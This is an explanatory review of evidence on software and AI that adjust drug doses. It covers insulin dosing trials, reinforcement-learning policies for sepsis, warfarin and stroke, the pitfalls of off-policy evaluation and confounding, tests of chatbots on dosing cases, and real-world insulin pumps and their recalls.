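Most people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin do not have a pump, and many take one injection of long-acting insulin a day. A simple written rule can guide the dose. The PREDICTIVE 303 trial tested one such rule in 2007. Patients averaged three morning glucose readings, added 3 units if the average was above 110 mg/dL, and subtracted 3 units if it was below 80. Their HbA1c fell slightly more than that of patients whose doctors adjusted the dose in the usual way. More than 5,000 people took part, so there is reasonable evidence that the rule works when patients apply it. An app does the arithmetic and reminds the patient to apply the rule.

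Bergenstal and colleagues tested d-Nav, the app that adjusts insulin doses weekly, in a trial published in 2019. They randomised 181 people with type 2 diabetes at three American centres to the app plus professional support or to professional support alone. Both groups had the same number of visits and phone calls over six months. HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point with the app and by 0.3 without it, while low glucose readings were about equally common in the two groups. The result is convincing because the groups had equal contact with staff, so extra attention does not explain the difference. The app probably did better because it changed doses far more often than a clinician could.

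The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease or recent repeated severe lows, for whom a missed change would be most dangerous. Clinicians stayed in contact with the participants and could step in.

In 2023, Nayak and colleagues published an eight-week trial of a voice assistant for people with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily injection of long-acting insulin. Sixteen people used a smart speaker at home to report their glucose and insulin use and receive dose instructions based on a protocol their clinician had chosen. Another sixteen kept a log and had their usual care.

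The median time to reach the best insulin dose was 15 days with the assistant. With usual care, more than half of the patients had not reached it when the trial ended on day 56. Thirteen of the sixteen people with the assistant reached their glucose target, compared with four of the sixteen without it. This difference is large for such a small trial, and it suggests that slow follow-up is a big part of the problem with ordinary insulin treatment. The trial is only weak evidence of safety, because with about two and a half person-years of use it would probably have missed even a fairly common serious error, such as the assistant mishearing a glucose reading once in every few hundred conversations.

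### Learned insulin dosing in hospital

Hospital patients are harder to dose because they may be fasting before surgery, fighting an infection or taking steroids. Nurses also check glucose several times a day, so software gets more data than it would from the same patient at home.

A Chinese group trained a model on hospital records to recommend insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. The group used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices lead to the best results over time. Most such dosing models have never been used to treat patients, but in a 2023 feasibility test, 16 hospital patients received doses based on this model's recommendations. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The test had no comparison group, and glucose usually improves in hospital when staff adjust insulin every day, so the result shows little about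 whether the model was better than a doctor.

In a randomised trial in China, published in 2025, Ying and colleagues assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to have their insulin dosed by either an AI-based system or senior physicians. Patients spent about 76% of the time in glucose range with the software and 74% with the physicians, which met the trial's aim of showing that the software was not meaningfully worse. Matching senior physicians is a respectable result, since many wards have nobody that experienced available overnight. But 149 short hospital stays add up to only a few person-years, which is too little to establish whether severe low blood glucose was more or less common with the software.

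A conventional control algorithm has produced a larger improvement. In a 2018 trial of 136 patients with type 2 diabetes on general wards in Britain and Switzerland, Bally and colleagues compared fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery with ordinary insulin injections. Patients' glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 66% of the time with the closed loop and 42% with injections. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. The result suggests that glucose readings every few minutes may matter more than the sophistication of the dosing model, but it doesn't prove that conventional algorithms outperform learned models, because the trials' comparison groups were very different.

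### Trials in depression and heart failure

Software has a less direct role in the available trials for other conditions. In AID-ME, researchers gave some doctors a program that combined an AI model for choosing an antidepressant with a guideline-based plan for following the patient. They gave other doctors only the guidelines and questionnaires. Among patients with enough follow-up, 12 of 42 in the program group recovered from depression, compared with none of 19 in the other group.

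The doctors made every decision, so AID-ME tested advice rather than autonomous dosing. The AI also came with reminders and regular questionnaires, and their effects cannot be separated from the effect of its choice of drug. With only 19 patients in the comparison group, a few recoveries would have changed the result considerably.

For heart failure, STRONG-HF tested a fast titration schedule that software could in principle follow. Clinicians raised several drugs to their full doses within about two weeks of patients leaving hospital. Among 1,078 patients, 15.2% of the fast group died or returned to hospital with heart failure within 180 days, compared with 23.3% of those given usual care. This strongly supports adjusting doses quickly, but clinicians also examined patients and tested their kidney function and potassium repeatedly as the doses rose. An app that followed the schedule without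 those checks would deliver a different and riskier treatment.

### Why insulin is easier to automate

A warfarin program gets far fewer chances than an insulin controller to correct a dose that is still acting. In Poller and colleagues' trial, patients had an INR test about once every 18 days.

| Drug | Typical time between readings | How long a dose or its effect lasts | Readings in that time |
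|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid-acting insulin | 5 minutes | About 4 hours | About 48 |
| Warfarin | 18 days | 2 to 5 days | Usually none or one |
| Lithium | 3 months | 4 to 5 days | Usually none |

The pump's glucose reading is also close to the outcome that matters, because low glucose is itself the emergency. An INR measures only part of the risk of bleeding, since a patient whose INR is in the target range can still bleed from a stomach ulcer. Lithium levels and depression scores also leave out much of what a doctor needs to know.

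Insulin dosing errors are also easier to reverse than warfarin errors. The pump can stop delivery within minutes, and the wearer can eat sugar. Someone who has taken too much warfarin can skip tablets, but the liver needs time to replace the missing clotting factors unless a doctor gives vitamin K or another treatment. However, because insulin wears off quickly, a person with type 1 diabetes can be in danger by the next morning if the pump's tubing fails, whereas missing one dose of warfarin usually does little harm.

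More frequent testing seems to improve warfarin control somewhat, but it may not make dosing easy to automate, because a dose change still takes time to have its full effect. The THINRS trial compared weekly home INR tests with monthly clinic tests in 2,922 American patients. Time in range was about 4 percentage points higher with home testing, but strokes, major bleeds and deaths were not significantly less common. The trial included only people who had shown that they could use the meter, and the clinic care used for comparison was already good.

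## Tests on past records, simulated patients and written cases

A trial large enough to detect rare harm from dosing software may need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers can test the same software on old hospital records, simulated patients or written cases within days, without putting anyone at risk. These tests can expose faults early, but they don't show what happens to a patient who takes the dose.

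### How software learns a dose from records

Developers train many dosing models, including the Chinese hospital insulin model described earlier, by reinforcement learning. Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, applied it to warfarin, and their model shows the four parts of the method:

- The **state** is what the software knows about the patient when it makes a decision. Here it consists of the latest INR, earlier INRs and the warfarin doses.
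- An **action** is one of the available choices. The model has seven, from cutting the weekly dose by more than 20% to raising it by more than 20%.
- The **reward** is a number that scores the result. Each day with an INR between 2 and 3 earns one point, and any other day earns nothing.
- The **policy** is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

The percentage table that RE-LY gave its clinics is also a policy, but people wrote it. Reinforcement learning instead searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Software can learn a board game by playing millions of games, even if it loses most of them. Researchers can't let dosing software practise on patients this way, so they train it on records of doses that clinicians chose.

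### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommended treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which intensive care doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten blood vessels).

The software assigned each four-hour period of a patient's record to one of 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The only reward came at the end, with 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died.

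For each state and treatment, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state. Suppose that after treatment A, 70% of patients move to a state worth 60 points and 30% to a state worth −40. Treatment A is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40, or 30 points. If treatment B is worth 10, the software chooses A. That choice changes the value of the states that lead to this one, so the software recalculates all the values and repeats the process until its choices stop changing.

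The full table has about 14 million entries (750 × 750 × 25). A similar group of 19,275 sepsis patients, averaging 13 four-hour intervals each, would supply only about 250,000 observed moves. The AI Clinician's developers therefore excluded treatments that clinicians had rarely or never used in a given state.

The learned policy scored higher than the clinicians, and on average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid. However, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 runs. They then built their own version using data from 5,366 patients. In one case, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

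Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had tested a different model on a fraction of the data and picked out one unusual patient. This is a fair objection to using the example as evidence about the original system, but the broader worry remains because the critics' version also had a high score.

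The four-hour intervals could also mislead the software. A patient's blood pressure might collapse at one o'clock, recover on a vasopressor by two, and average out as normal over the interval. The record would then appear to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone who didn't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a first compromise between the available data and the speed of change.

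The two groups also disagreed about what to reward the software for. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward it for keeping blood pressure up, so that it could learn what each dose does. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving such short-term numbers has sometimes worsened survival in trials. Survival is what matters to patients, but a single result after 90 days gives little information about which of a dozen doses helped.

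Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system could treat patients, and wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to set doses in a closed loop. To reassure readers, they also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment that the software recommended. But in the other 237 states, almost a third, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, so the records contain little evidence about its effects.

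### Why 20,000 records can shrink to 20

Estimating how well a new policy would have worked from records of other people's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Each patient's weight is the product, over all the decisions, of this ratio:

chance that the new policy picks the dose given ÷ chance that clinicians picked it

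If the new policy always picks one particular dose, the top of the ratio is 1 when the clinician gave that dose and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch makes the whole product zero, so the patient drops out of the estimate.

Suppose each record contains ten dosing decisions, and clinicians chose the AI's recommended dose half the time. The chance that a record matches the AI's recommendations on all ten decisions is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so about 20 of 20,000 records would match. Each of those 20 patients would represent about a thousand patients in the estimate, and one extra death among the 20 would raise the estimated death rate by 5 percentage points.

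| How often clinicians chose the recommended dose | Records left after 10 decisions | Records left after 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 565 | 16 |
| 90% | 6,974 | 2,432 |

The method therefore works best for a policy that differs little from what doctors already do, but such a policy also has the least potential to improve care.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same problem in real sepsis records. Komorowski co-wrote the paper, which came out a few months before the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate for the learned policy. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of about 15 hours, compared with about 52 for all patients, so they were probably much less ill. Even for a policy that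 always copied the clinicians' most common choice, only 167 patients counted.

A policy of never treating anyone scored best under one of the estimators. The only records that matched this policy were of patients who had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, and most of those patients survived. Komorowski and colleagues explained the no-drug policy's good score in their own results the same way. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their argument makes this particular error less likely but is not enough to make the estimate reliable.

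A policy can also score well by withholding treatment only from the sickest patients. Doctors almost never do that, so the records of the patients who died would get almost no weight. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives this as a reason for not using off-policy evaluation in sepsis at all.

Researchers can avoid discarding records by building a model that predicts how patients would have responded to the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues tried this too, and their model gave the learned policy a score of about 70. A policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 for stays of typical length, because their calculation gave less weight to later rewards. The model in effect predicted that every patient would survive and leave intensive care in half the usual time.

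Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting death rates against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the software recommended. A death rate that is lowest where the gap is zero is weak evidence that the software is right, because Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody.

The learned policy also depended on how the researchers grouped patients into states. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the grouping with the same data and method but a different random starting point, the new policy recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time.

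### When sicker patients get more of the drug

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. If the record doesn't capture how sick they were, the treatment can appear to have killed them. For example, a drug might cut the death rate by a sixth, from 60% to 50% in severe cases and from 12% to 10% in mild ones. If doctors give it to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones, the death rate can still be higher among treated patients than among untreated ones.

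| | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe cases | 800 | 400 | 200 | 120 |
| 1,000 mild cases | 200 | 20 | 800 | 96 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 216 (22%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who received it died almost twice as often. Software that couldn't tell severe cases from mild ones would learn to withhold it. This problem is called confounding, and adding more records doesn't fix it. A hospital can record hundreds of measurements and still miss the reason a doctor was worried, such as grey skin or a patient who had stopped answering questions.

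Rare treatments create a related problem. Suppose half of 400 severely ill patients died on the usual treatment, while only one of four died without it. The software may prefer no treatment because of those four patients. If the true death rate without treatment were 60%, one death or none among four patients would still happen by chance about 18% of the time, and in a system with hundreds of states, such a result has many chances to occur. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites earlier work that gives this as a reason learned policies may recommend dangerous treatment for the most severely ill. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

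Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose between anticoagulants, antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, and combinations with a statin. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months. With one version of the reward, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 points, a result that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that only an extremely strong hidden factor could account for this difference.

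But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was on the first day. Rhee used each patient's condition on arrival to predict the outcome, then rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The policy could now get a higher reward for a patient with a severe stroke who ended up moderately disabled than for a patient with a mild stroke who recovered as expected. The apparent improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The sensitivity check missed this bias because it tests for hidden influences on the choice of treatment, and the bias was in the reward.

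This is a preprint by one researcher using one registry, and Rhee estimates that the correction could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. The study also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could improve stroke treatment, since over 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation already received an anticoagulant, which left little room for improvement. The first result, 0.0101, was only about 6% of the smallest difference that stroke researchers consider important to a patient.

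A policy can also go wrong because it has too few actions to choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let software decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once the software could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A renewal service that can only approve or refuse has a similar limitation when a patient needs half the dose.

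### Learned policies for warfarin, heparin, vasopressin and insulin

Warfarin suits this method better than sepsis does, because every INR gives some feedback on the last dose. Petch and colleagues trained their policy on 22,502 patients from three large trials. They tested it on 5,730 patients from RE-LY by checking whether clinics whose doses were closer to its recommendations had better results, rather than by importance sampling.

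| For each 10-point rise in a clinic's agreement | Learned policy | RE-LY's dosing table |
|---|---|---|
| Time in therapeutic range | 6.8 points higher | 6.1 points higher |
| Strokes, other clots and major bleeds | 11% lower | 10% lower |

A neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of doses did about as well as a simple dosing rule made up of six lines of percentages. Petch and colleagues acknowledge this and stress how effective such a rule can be. Adding age, weight, other medicines and similar details did not improve the model. The researchers suspect it had learned chance patterns in the training data that did not hold in the fourth trial.

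Petch and colleagues checked whether better overall care explained the link by looking at patients at the same clinics who took dabigatran, which needs no INR adjustment. Those patients had only 4% fewer events for each 10-point rise, a difference that could have been due to chance. This supports the idea that warfarin dosing itself matters, although it doesn't rule out some effect of better care.

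The researchers prepared the records in a way that limits what the result can show about rapid change. They ended a patient's sequence of doses at any stroke, major bleed, hospital stay or gap of more than 90 days between visits, and started a new one afterwards. This is reasonable for a model meant for routine outpatient care, but it removes some of the weeks in which a dose is most likely to become wrong. All four trials had already excluded people with severe kidney impairment. The learned policy also made larger dose changes than the table. When the INR was below 1.5, it raised the dose by more than 20% in 63% of cases, whereas the table never raises it by more than 15%.

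A Chinese group trained another warfarin policy to set doses in hospital for patients who had just had a heart valve replaced. According to *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose*, 80.8% of the 1,260 test patients would have left hospital with an INR in the target range and never gone above 3 on the software's doses, compared with 41.6% on the doses that clinicians gave. The 80.8% is a prediction, because no patient took the software's doses. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of 14 studies from 2022 to 2025, found that only three reported any safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

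Heparin, an injected anticoagulant, gives faster feedback than warfarin because clotting tests reflect a dose change within hours. Nemati and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive heparin doses from intensive care records in which the original dosing was often poor, according to *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*. Frequent test results make it easier to judge each dose, but confounding remains because doctors may give less heparin to patients who already look likely to bleed.

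The OVISS study developed a policy for when to start vasopressin, a hormone that doctors add when the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. The policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier research would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a 5% relative reduction in deaths, with a plausible range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The guide adds that better timing could still explain a larger benefit, because some analyses suggest that it matters which patients get the drug and when.

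A randomised trial, VASSPR, is comparing starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with starting at 0.4, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. The trial can show whether an earlier start helps on average, but not whether the algorithm picks the right moment for each patient, because both groups follow a fixed threshold.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* estimates from past records how well its software's dosing policy would have worked, and also compares the software's hourly insulin doses with expert opinion. Two endocrinologists recommended doses for ten patients from each of two data sets, after seeing everything that later happened to them. The software saw only the patient's current state, yet in the first data set its doses differed from the experts'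 by an average of 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for the doctors who had treated the patients. In the second, which came from outside the original data, the averages were closer, at 1.90 and 2.24 units. The result is promising, but it includes no glucose readings taken after the software's doses, unlike the results for learned insulin models that researchers have tried on hospital patients.

### Simulated patients

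A simulator uses equations to estimate the outcomes missing from past records. The best-known one in diabetes comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests before trials of closed-loop insulin in people. It contains 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, who differ in weight, sensitivity to insulin and how fast they absorb food.

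When a virtual patient eats 60 g of carbohydrate, the equations track it from the stomach to the gut and then into the blood. Insulin delivered under the skin reaches the blood after a delay, then makes the liver release less glucose and muscle take up more. The simulator adds realistic errors to the true glucose level and passes the result to the dosing algorithm as a sensor reading. The algorithm sets the next dose, and the cycle repeats. Later versions added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and changes in insulin sensitivity over the day.

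Researchers can use simulated patients to test situations that would be dangerous for real people, such as a meal dose given twice. They can also run the same virtual day with two algorithms, so that only the insulin dosing differs. A controller that gives too much insulin because it ignores earlier doses that are still acting should fail in simulation before anybody wears it.

The standard simulator does not model infections, steroid tablets, alcohol or the menstrual cycle, and it treats a meal as carbohydrate without fat or protein. Research groups have built separate extensions for exercise. An engineer could imitate an infection by making a virtual patient 30% less sensitive to insulin for three days, but the result would depend on the engineer's guess about how an infection affects the patient. Real patients may also vomit, stop eating, forget to tell the pump about a snack or lie on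 the sensor.

People sometimes overstate what the simulator's approval covers. *Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models* calls it "validated" by the FDA and uses an open-source version to compare meal plans from two language models, finding a difference of about 1.5% in the rise in glucose after meals. The FDA's decision concerned early tests of insulin algorithms, so it gives no particular reason to trust the simulator to measure such a small difference between diets.

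Tests on simulated warfarin patients have found a weakness in learned dosing policies that might be hard to see in hospital records. In *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, a learned policy gave patients of the same age and weight the same starting dose, although their needs may differ widely. The dose was high enough for the least sensitive of them, so more sensitive patients went above the target range and the policy then cut their doses sharply to bring them back. It could also fail to learn sensible doses for high INRs. The researchers could trace the cause because they had set each virtual patient's sensitivity.

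A simulator built from records can have the same confounding as the records, even if it reproduces past outcomes perfectly. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of sepsis under the clinicians' own treatment, and 22.47% ended in death, against 22.5% in reality. The model therefore fits the past on average, but that doesn't show it can predict the effect of changing treatment. In the earlier table of 2,000 imaginary patients, a model that ignored severity would reproduce the overall death rate of 32% exactly, yet predict a fall to 22% if doctors stopped using the drug, when the true rate would rise to 36%.

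### Language models and dosing cases

Language models have no built-in equations for a drug, and most have not learned from doses and their results the way a reinforcement learning system does. Researchers usually test them by writing a short case and comparing the model's answer with a guideline or those of experts.

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, tested six chatbots on three cases of kidney failure between July and September 2025. They used mostly free versions, including ChatGPT with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. The questions were about cefepime and meropenem, two antibiotics that the kidneys remove. Six specialists each gave the cases to every chatbot, and one person per chatbot also repeated them three times.

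| Chatbot | Agreement with research literature | Agreement with a hospital drug reference | Average variation in daily dose when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

**Different answers to the same case** were common, and only OpenEvidence gave the same dose most of the time. A variation of 100% means the highest daily dose was twice the lowest, so ChatGPT's highest was on average more than five times its lowest. Some variation is understandable, because experts also disagree about these patients and Claude's agreement depended heavily on which reference the researchers used, but 1 g and 5 g a day cannot both be right for the same patient.

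An answer that looks careful can contain arithmetic errors. For a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, Claude worked through several equations and recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day. It gave the hourly rate as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram, but the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. A calculator would have caught the misplaced decimal point, but not that the dose itself was too low. The recommended dose was at most half of the 800 to 1,200 mg a day that the researchers drew from the literature.

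The adult case shows that the choice of equation matters too. A 25-year-old woman's creatinine has doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL in a day, and she has passed no urine for 24 hours. The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives her a clearance of about 27 mL per minute, but her true clearance is probably close to zero. Creatinine takes days to accumulate after the kidneys stop, so software could apply the formula correctly and still overestimate how fast she removes the drug.

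**Omissions** are easier to see when researchers give the model a whole patient record. *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, from March 2025, compared GPT-4 with physicians on the records of 50 people with type 2 diabetes. GPT-4 left out an average of 1.76 drugs that the guideline recommended, while the physicians left out 1.15. But it added fewer unnecessary drugs and made about as many dose errors. A cautious model can therefore look safe when judged by unnecessary drugs while leaving patients undertreated.

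Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, designed a more careful test of omissions. They wrote 100 cases of chronic kidney disease, 75 of which lacked a treatment the patient should have had. The other 25 were decoys, without which a model that reported a missing drug every time would get a perfect score. They gave each case to four models three times, with the setting for random variation at zero, and concentrated on borderline cases, where a good average could hide serious disagreement.

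**Failure to ask for missing information** is the most relevant error for drugs whose dose changes quickly. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 messages in which a parent reports that a child with type 1 diabetes has a glucose between 250 and 400 mg/dL and asks what to do. The messages left out when the child last had insulin, so an extra dose could stack on an earlier one. A pump such as Control-IQ subtracts insulin that is still working, but a chatbot can't account for that insulin unless somebody provides the information.

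Healey and colleagues counted how often a model recommended insulin immediately without adequately warning the parent to allow for earlier doses. The rate was 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 58% for Claude's chat interface and 98% for the ordinary ChatGPT interface. When the message mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal, the error became very rare in all four models tested that way. The models could evidently use this information, but they often gave advice without asking for it.

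The researchers' standard was strict, counting a warning not to repeat the dose too soon only if it also covered insulin already in the body. Another language model graded most of the answers, but its grades closely matched a human reviewer's. Many parents have a care plan that tells them how long to wait between doses, so the percentages are not direct estimates of how many children would be harmed.

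Two other insulin studies show how hard it can be to tell whether a dose is wrong. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, gave ChatGPT the details of 60 women who needed insulin for diabetes in pregnancy. Its starting doses were on average 13.3 units a day higher than the ones clinicians had prescribed. Nobody took those doses, so we don't know whether they would have caused low blood sugar or controlled glucose sooner. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, from February 2026, five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations from three small models further trained on health records. Average scores for usefulness were above 4 out of 5, but at least one rater considered 32 of the recommendations potentially risky, which matters more than the average for software that sends advice straight to patients.

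Some of these results are probably out of date. GPT-4 was already old when its diabetes study came out, and companies have replaced the free chatbots of summer 2025. Current models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and a developer can avoid most of the rest by having a fixed program do the calculation, as UpDoc does with insulin. The missing-insulin result is less likely to be out of date, because Opus 5.5 is a recent model and made the error in a third of cases. None of these language-model studies tested warfarin, lithium or clozapine, and it would be risky to assume that a model that handles cefepime well would also question a lithium renewal when it should.

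### What a written case cannot test

Whoever writes a case decides which facts matter and includes them. The case of the woman with failing kidneys includes two creatinine results and a note that she has passed no urine. A renewal service might have only her pharmacy record and her statement that she feels tired. A model given the March creatinine of the 81-year-old apixaban patient can halve her dose. If it has only the January result, it will probably renew the full dose, and an examiner with the same file would mark that answer correct.

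Researchers can make the test harder by leaving out the result and giving the software credit for requesting it, much as Healey and colleagues did with insulin. This tests whether the software asks a sensible question, but not whether a real patient would understand it, remember the ibuprofen or get to a laboratory that week. It also can't show whether the software would detect a change that nobody reports, because a change missing from the text can't affect the answer.

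Rates of agreement with doctors, including those Doctronic has reported for its renewal software, have the same limitation. The doctor and the software can agree and both be wrong if they use the same incomplete record.

The earlier formula for delay shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a model decides correctly in 95% of written cases but receives information about a real change at only 30% of renewals. Each renewal then has about a 29% chance (0.95 × 0.30) of catching a change, and with 90-day supplies the average delay is about 271 days. A perfect model would reduce the delay to 255 days, while doubling the imperfect model's chance of receiving the information would reduce it to about 113 days.

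## Automated insulin delivery in everyday use

Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses have been on sale in the United States since 2017, and hundreds of thousands of people now wear one. They provide the longest record of software changing drug doses unattended. The record includes problems that rarely appear in written cases and short trials, such as leaking tubes, flat batteries and a phone app that lost decimal points.

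### Glucose control outside trials

Many wearers upload their readings to the pump maker's servers, so researchers can analyse far more people than a trial could enrol. The review *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* gives results for Control-IQ and for Medtronic's MiniMed 780G. Another review, *Closed-loop therapy*, covers a year's use of Omnipod 5, Insulet's disposable pod that sticks to the skin and contains both the pump and the insulin.

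| System and users | Number of people | Time in glucose range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G, Europe, Middle East and Africa | over 100,000 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Control-IQ, United States | over 20,000 | 71.5% | 1% |
| Omnipod 5, adults | 47,740 | 66% | 0.9% |
| Omnipod 5, aged 2 to 17 | 22,162 | 61% | 1.2% |

The Control-IQ result is almost identical to the 71% in its main trial, which suggests that the benefit was not limited to carefully selected volunteers. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users and found that the automation was active for a median of 94.2% of the time.

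Databases like these over-represent people who get on well with the device. Breton and Kovatchev included only users with more than 12 months of data after starting, which excluded anyone who stopped within the first year. The earliest customers may also be the most enthusiastic. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022), the first report on that device, covered 4,120 users, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic. Those users averaged 76.2% of the time in range, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, about four points more than the later group of 100,000.

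The table can't show which system is best, because different people chose each one. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) noted in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* that no randomised trial had compared the commercial hybrid systems directly. Results also depend partly on settings chosen by a clinician or the wearer, not just on the algorithm. Control-IQ users with more aggressive settings spent more time in range and slightly more time below it.

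Rare emergencies also have little effect on average glucose. Eight hours without insulin, perhaps because the tubing came out overnight, is 0.09% of a year, so a person could be hospitalized with ketoacidosis and still have an excellent annual time in range.

### Three explanations for one high reading

If a wearer wakes up with a glucose of 300 mg/dL, the sensor, the software or the pump may have failed. The sensor may have wrongly read 100 all night, in which case the software correctly held back insulin based on those readings. The sensor may have been accurate, but the software miscalculated the dose. Or the software may have ordered the right dose, but the insulin leaked out of the pump.

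A faulty sensor, a dosing miscalculation and an insulin leak can all leave the wearer with the same high glucose, but each needs a different response. A finger-prick test reveals a faulty sensor. Switching off the automation stops a miscalculation but does not fix a leak, which calls for a new pod, new tubing or an injection.

Recent US recalls include examples of all these faults. The FDA uses the word "recall" for software updates and new instructions as well as for device returns. Class I, the most serious category, means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

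### Abbott's sensors: sound decisions on bad data

In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line. The warning covered about 3 million sensors, HealthDay reported.

A person who believes their glucose is low may eat extra carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. Injuries reached 860 by 7 January 2026, with no further deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. About 60 of the first 700 or so injuries happened in the United States, and none of those was fatal. Abbott told customers to check their serial numbers, throw away affected sensors and use a blood glucose meter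 when a reading did not match their symptoms. The FDA classified the recall as Class I in February.

The FDA describes harm from decisions people make themselves, and it gives no separate count for people whose sensor was controlling a pump. Some automated pumps take readings from the Libre 3 Plus. If the wearer's true glucose is 220 and the sensor reads 90, an algorithm like Control-IQ will reduce background insulin, and stop it if the reading falls towards 70. This protects people from low glucose when the reading is accurate, but here it would prolong a high, and the algorithm could not detect that the wearer was thirsty and felt ill.

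### Control-IQ+: errors in the dosing software

Cases where the software chose the wrong dose despite accurate glucose readings are harder to find in the recall records, but Tandem had two in 2025. The first affected version 7.9 of its pump software. When the pump lost contact with the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software misjudged the glucose trend and could deliver too much or too little insulin, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025).

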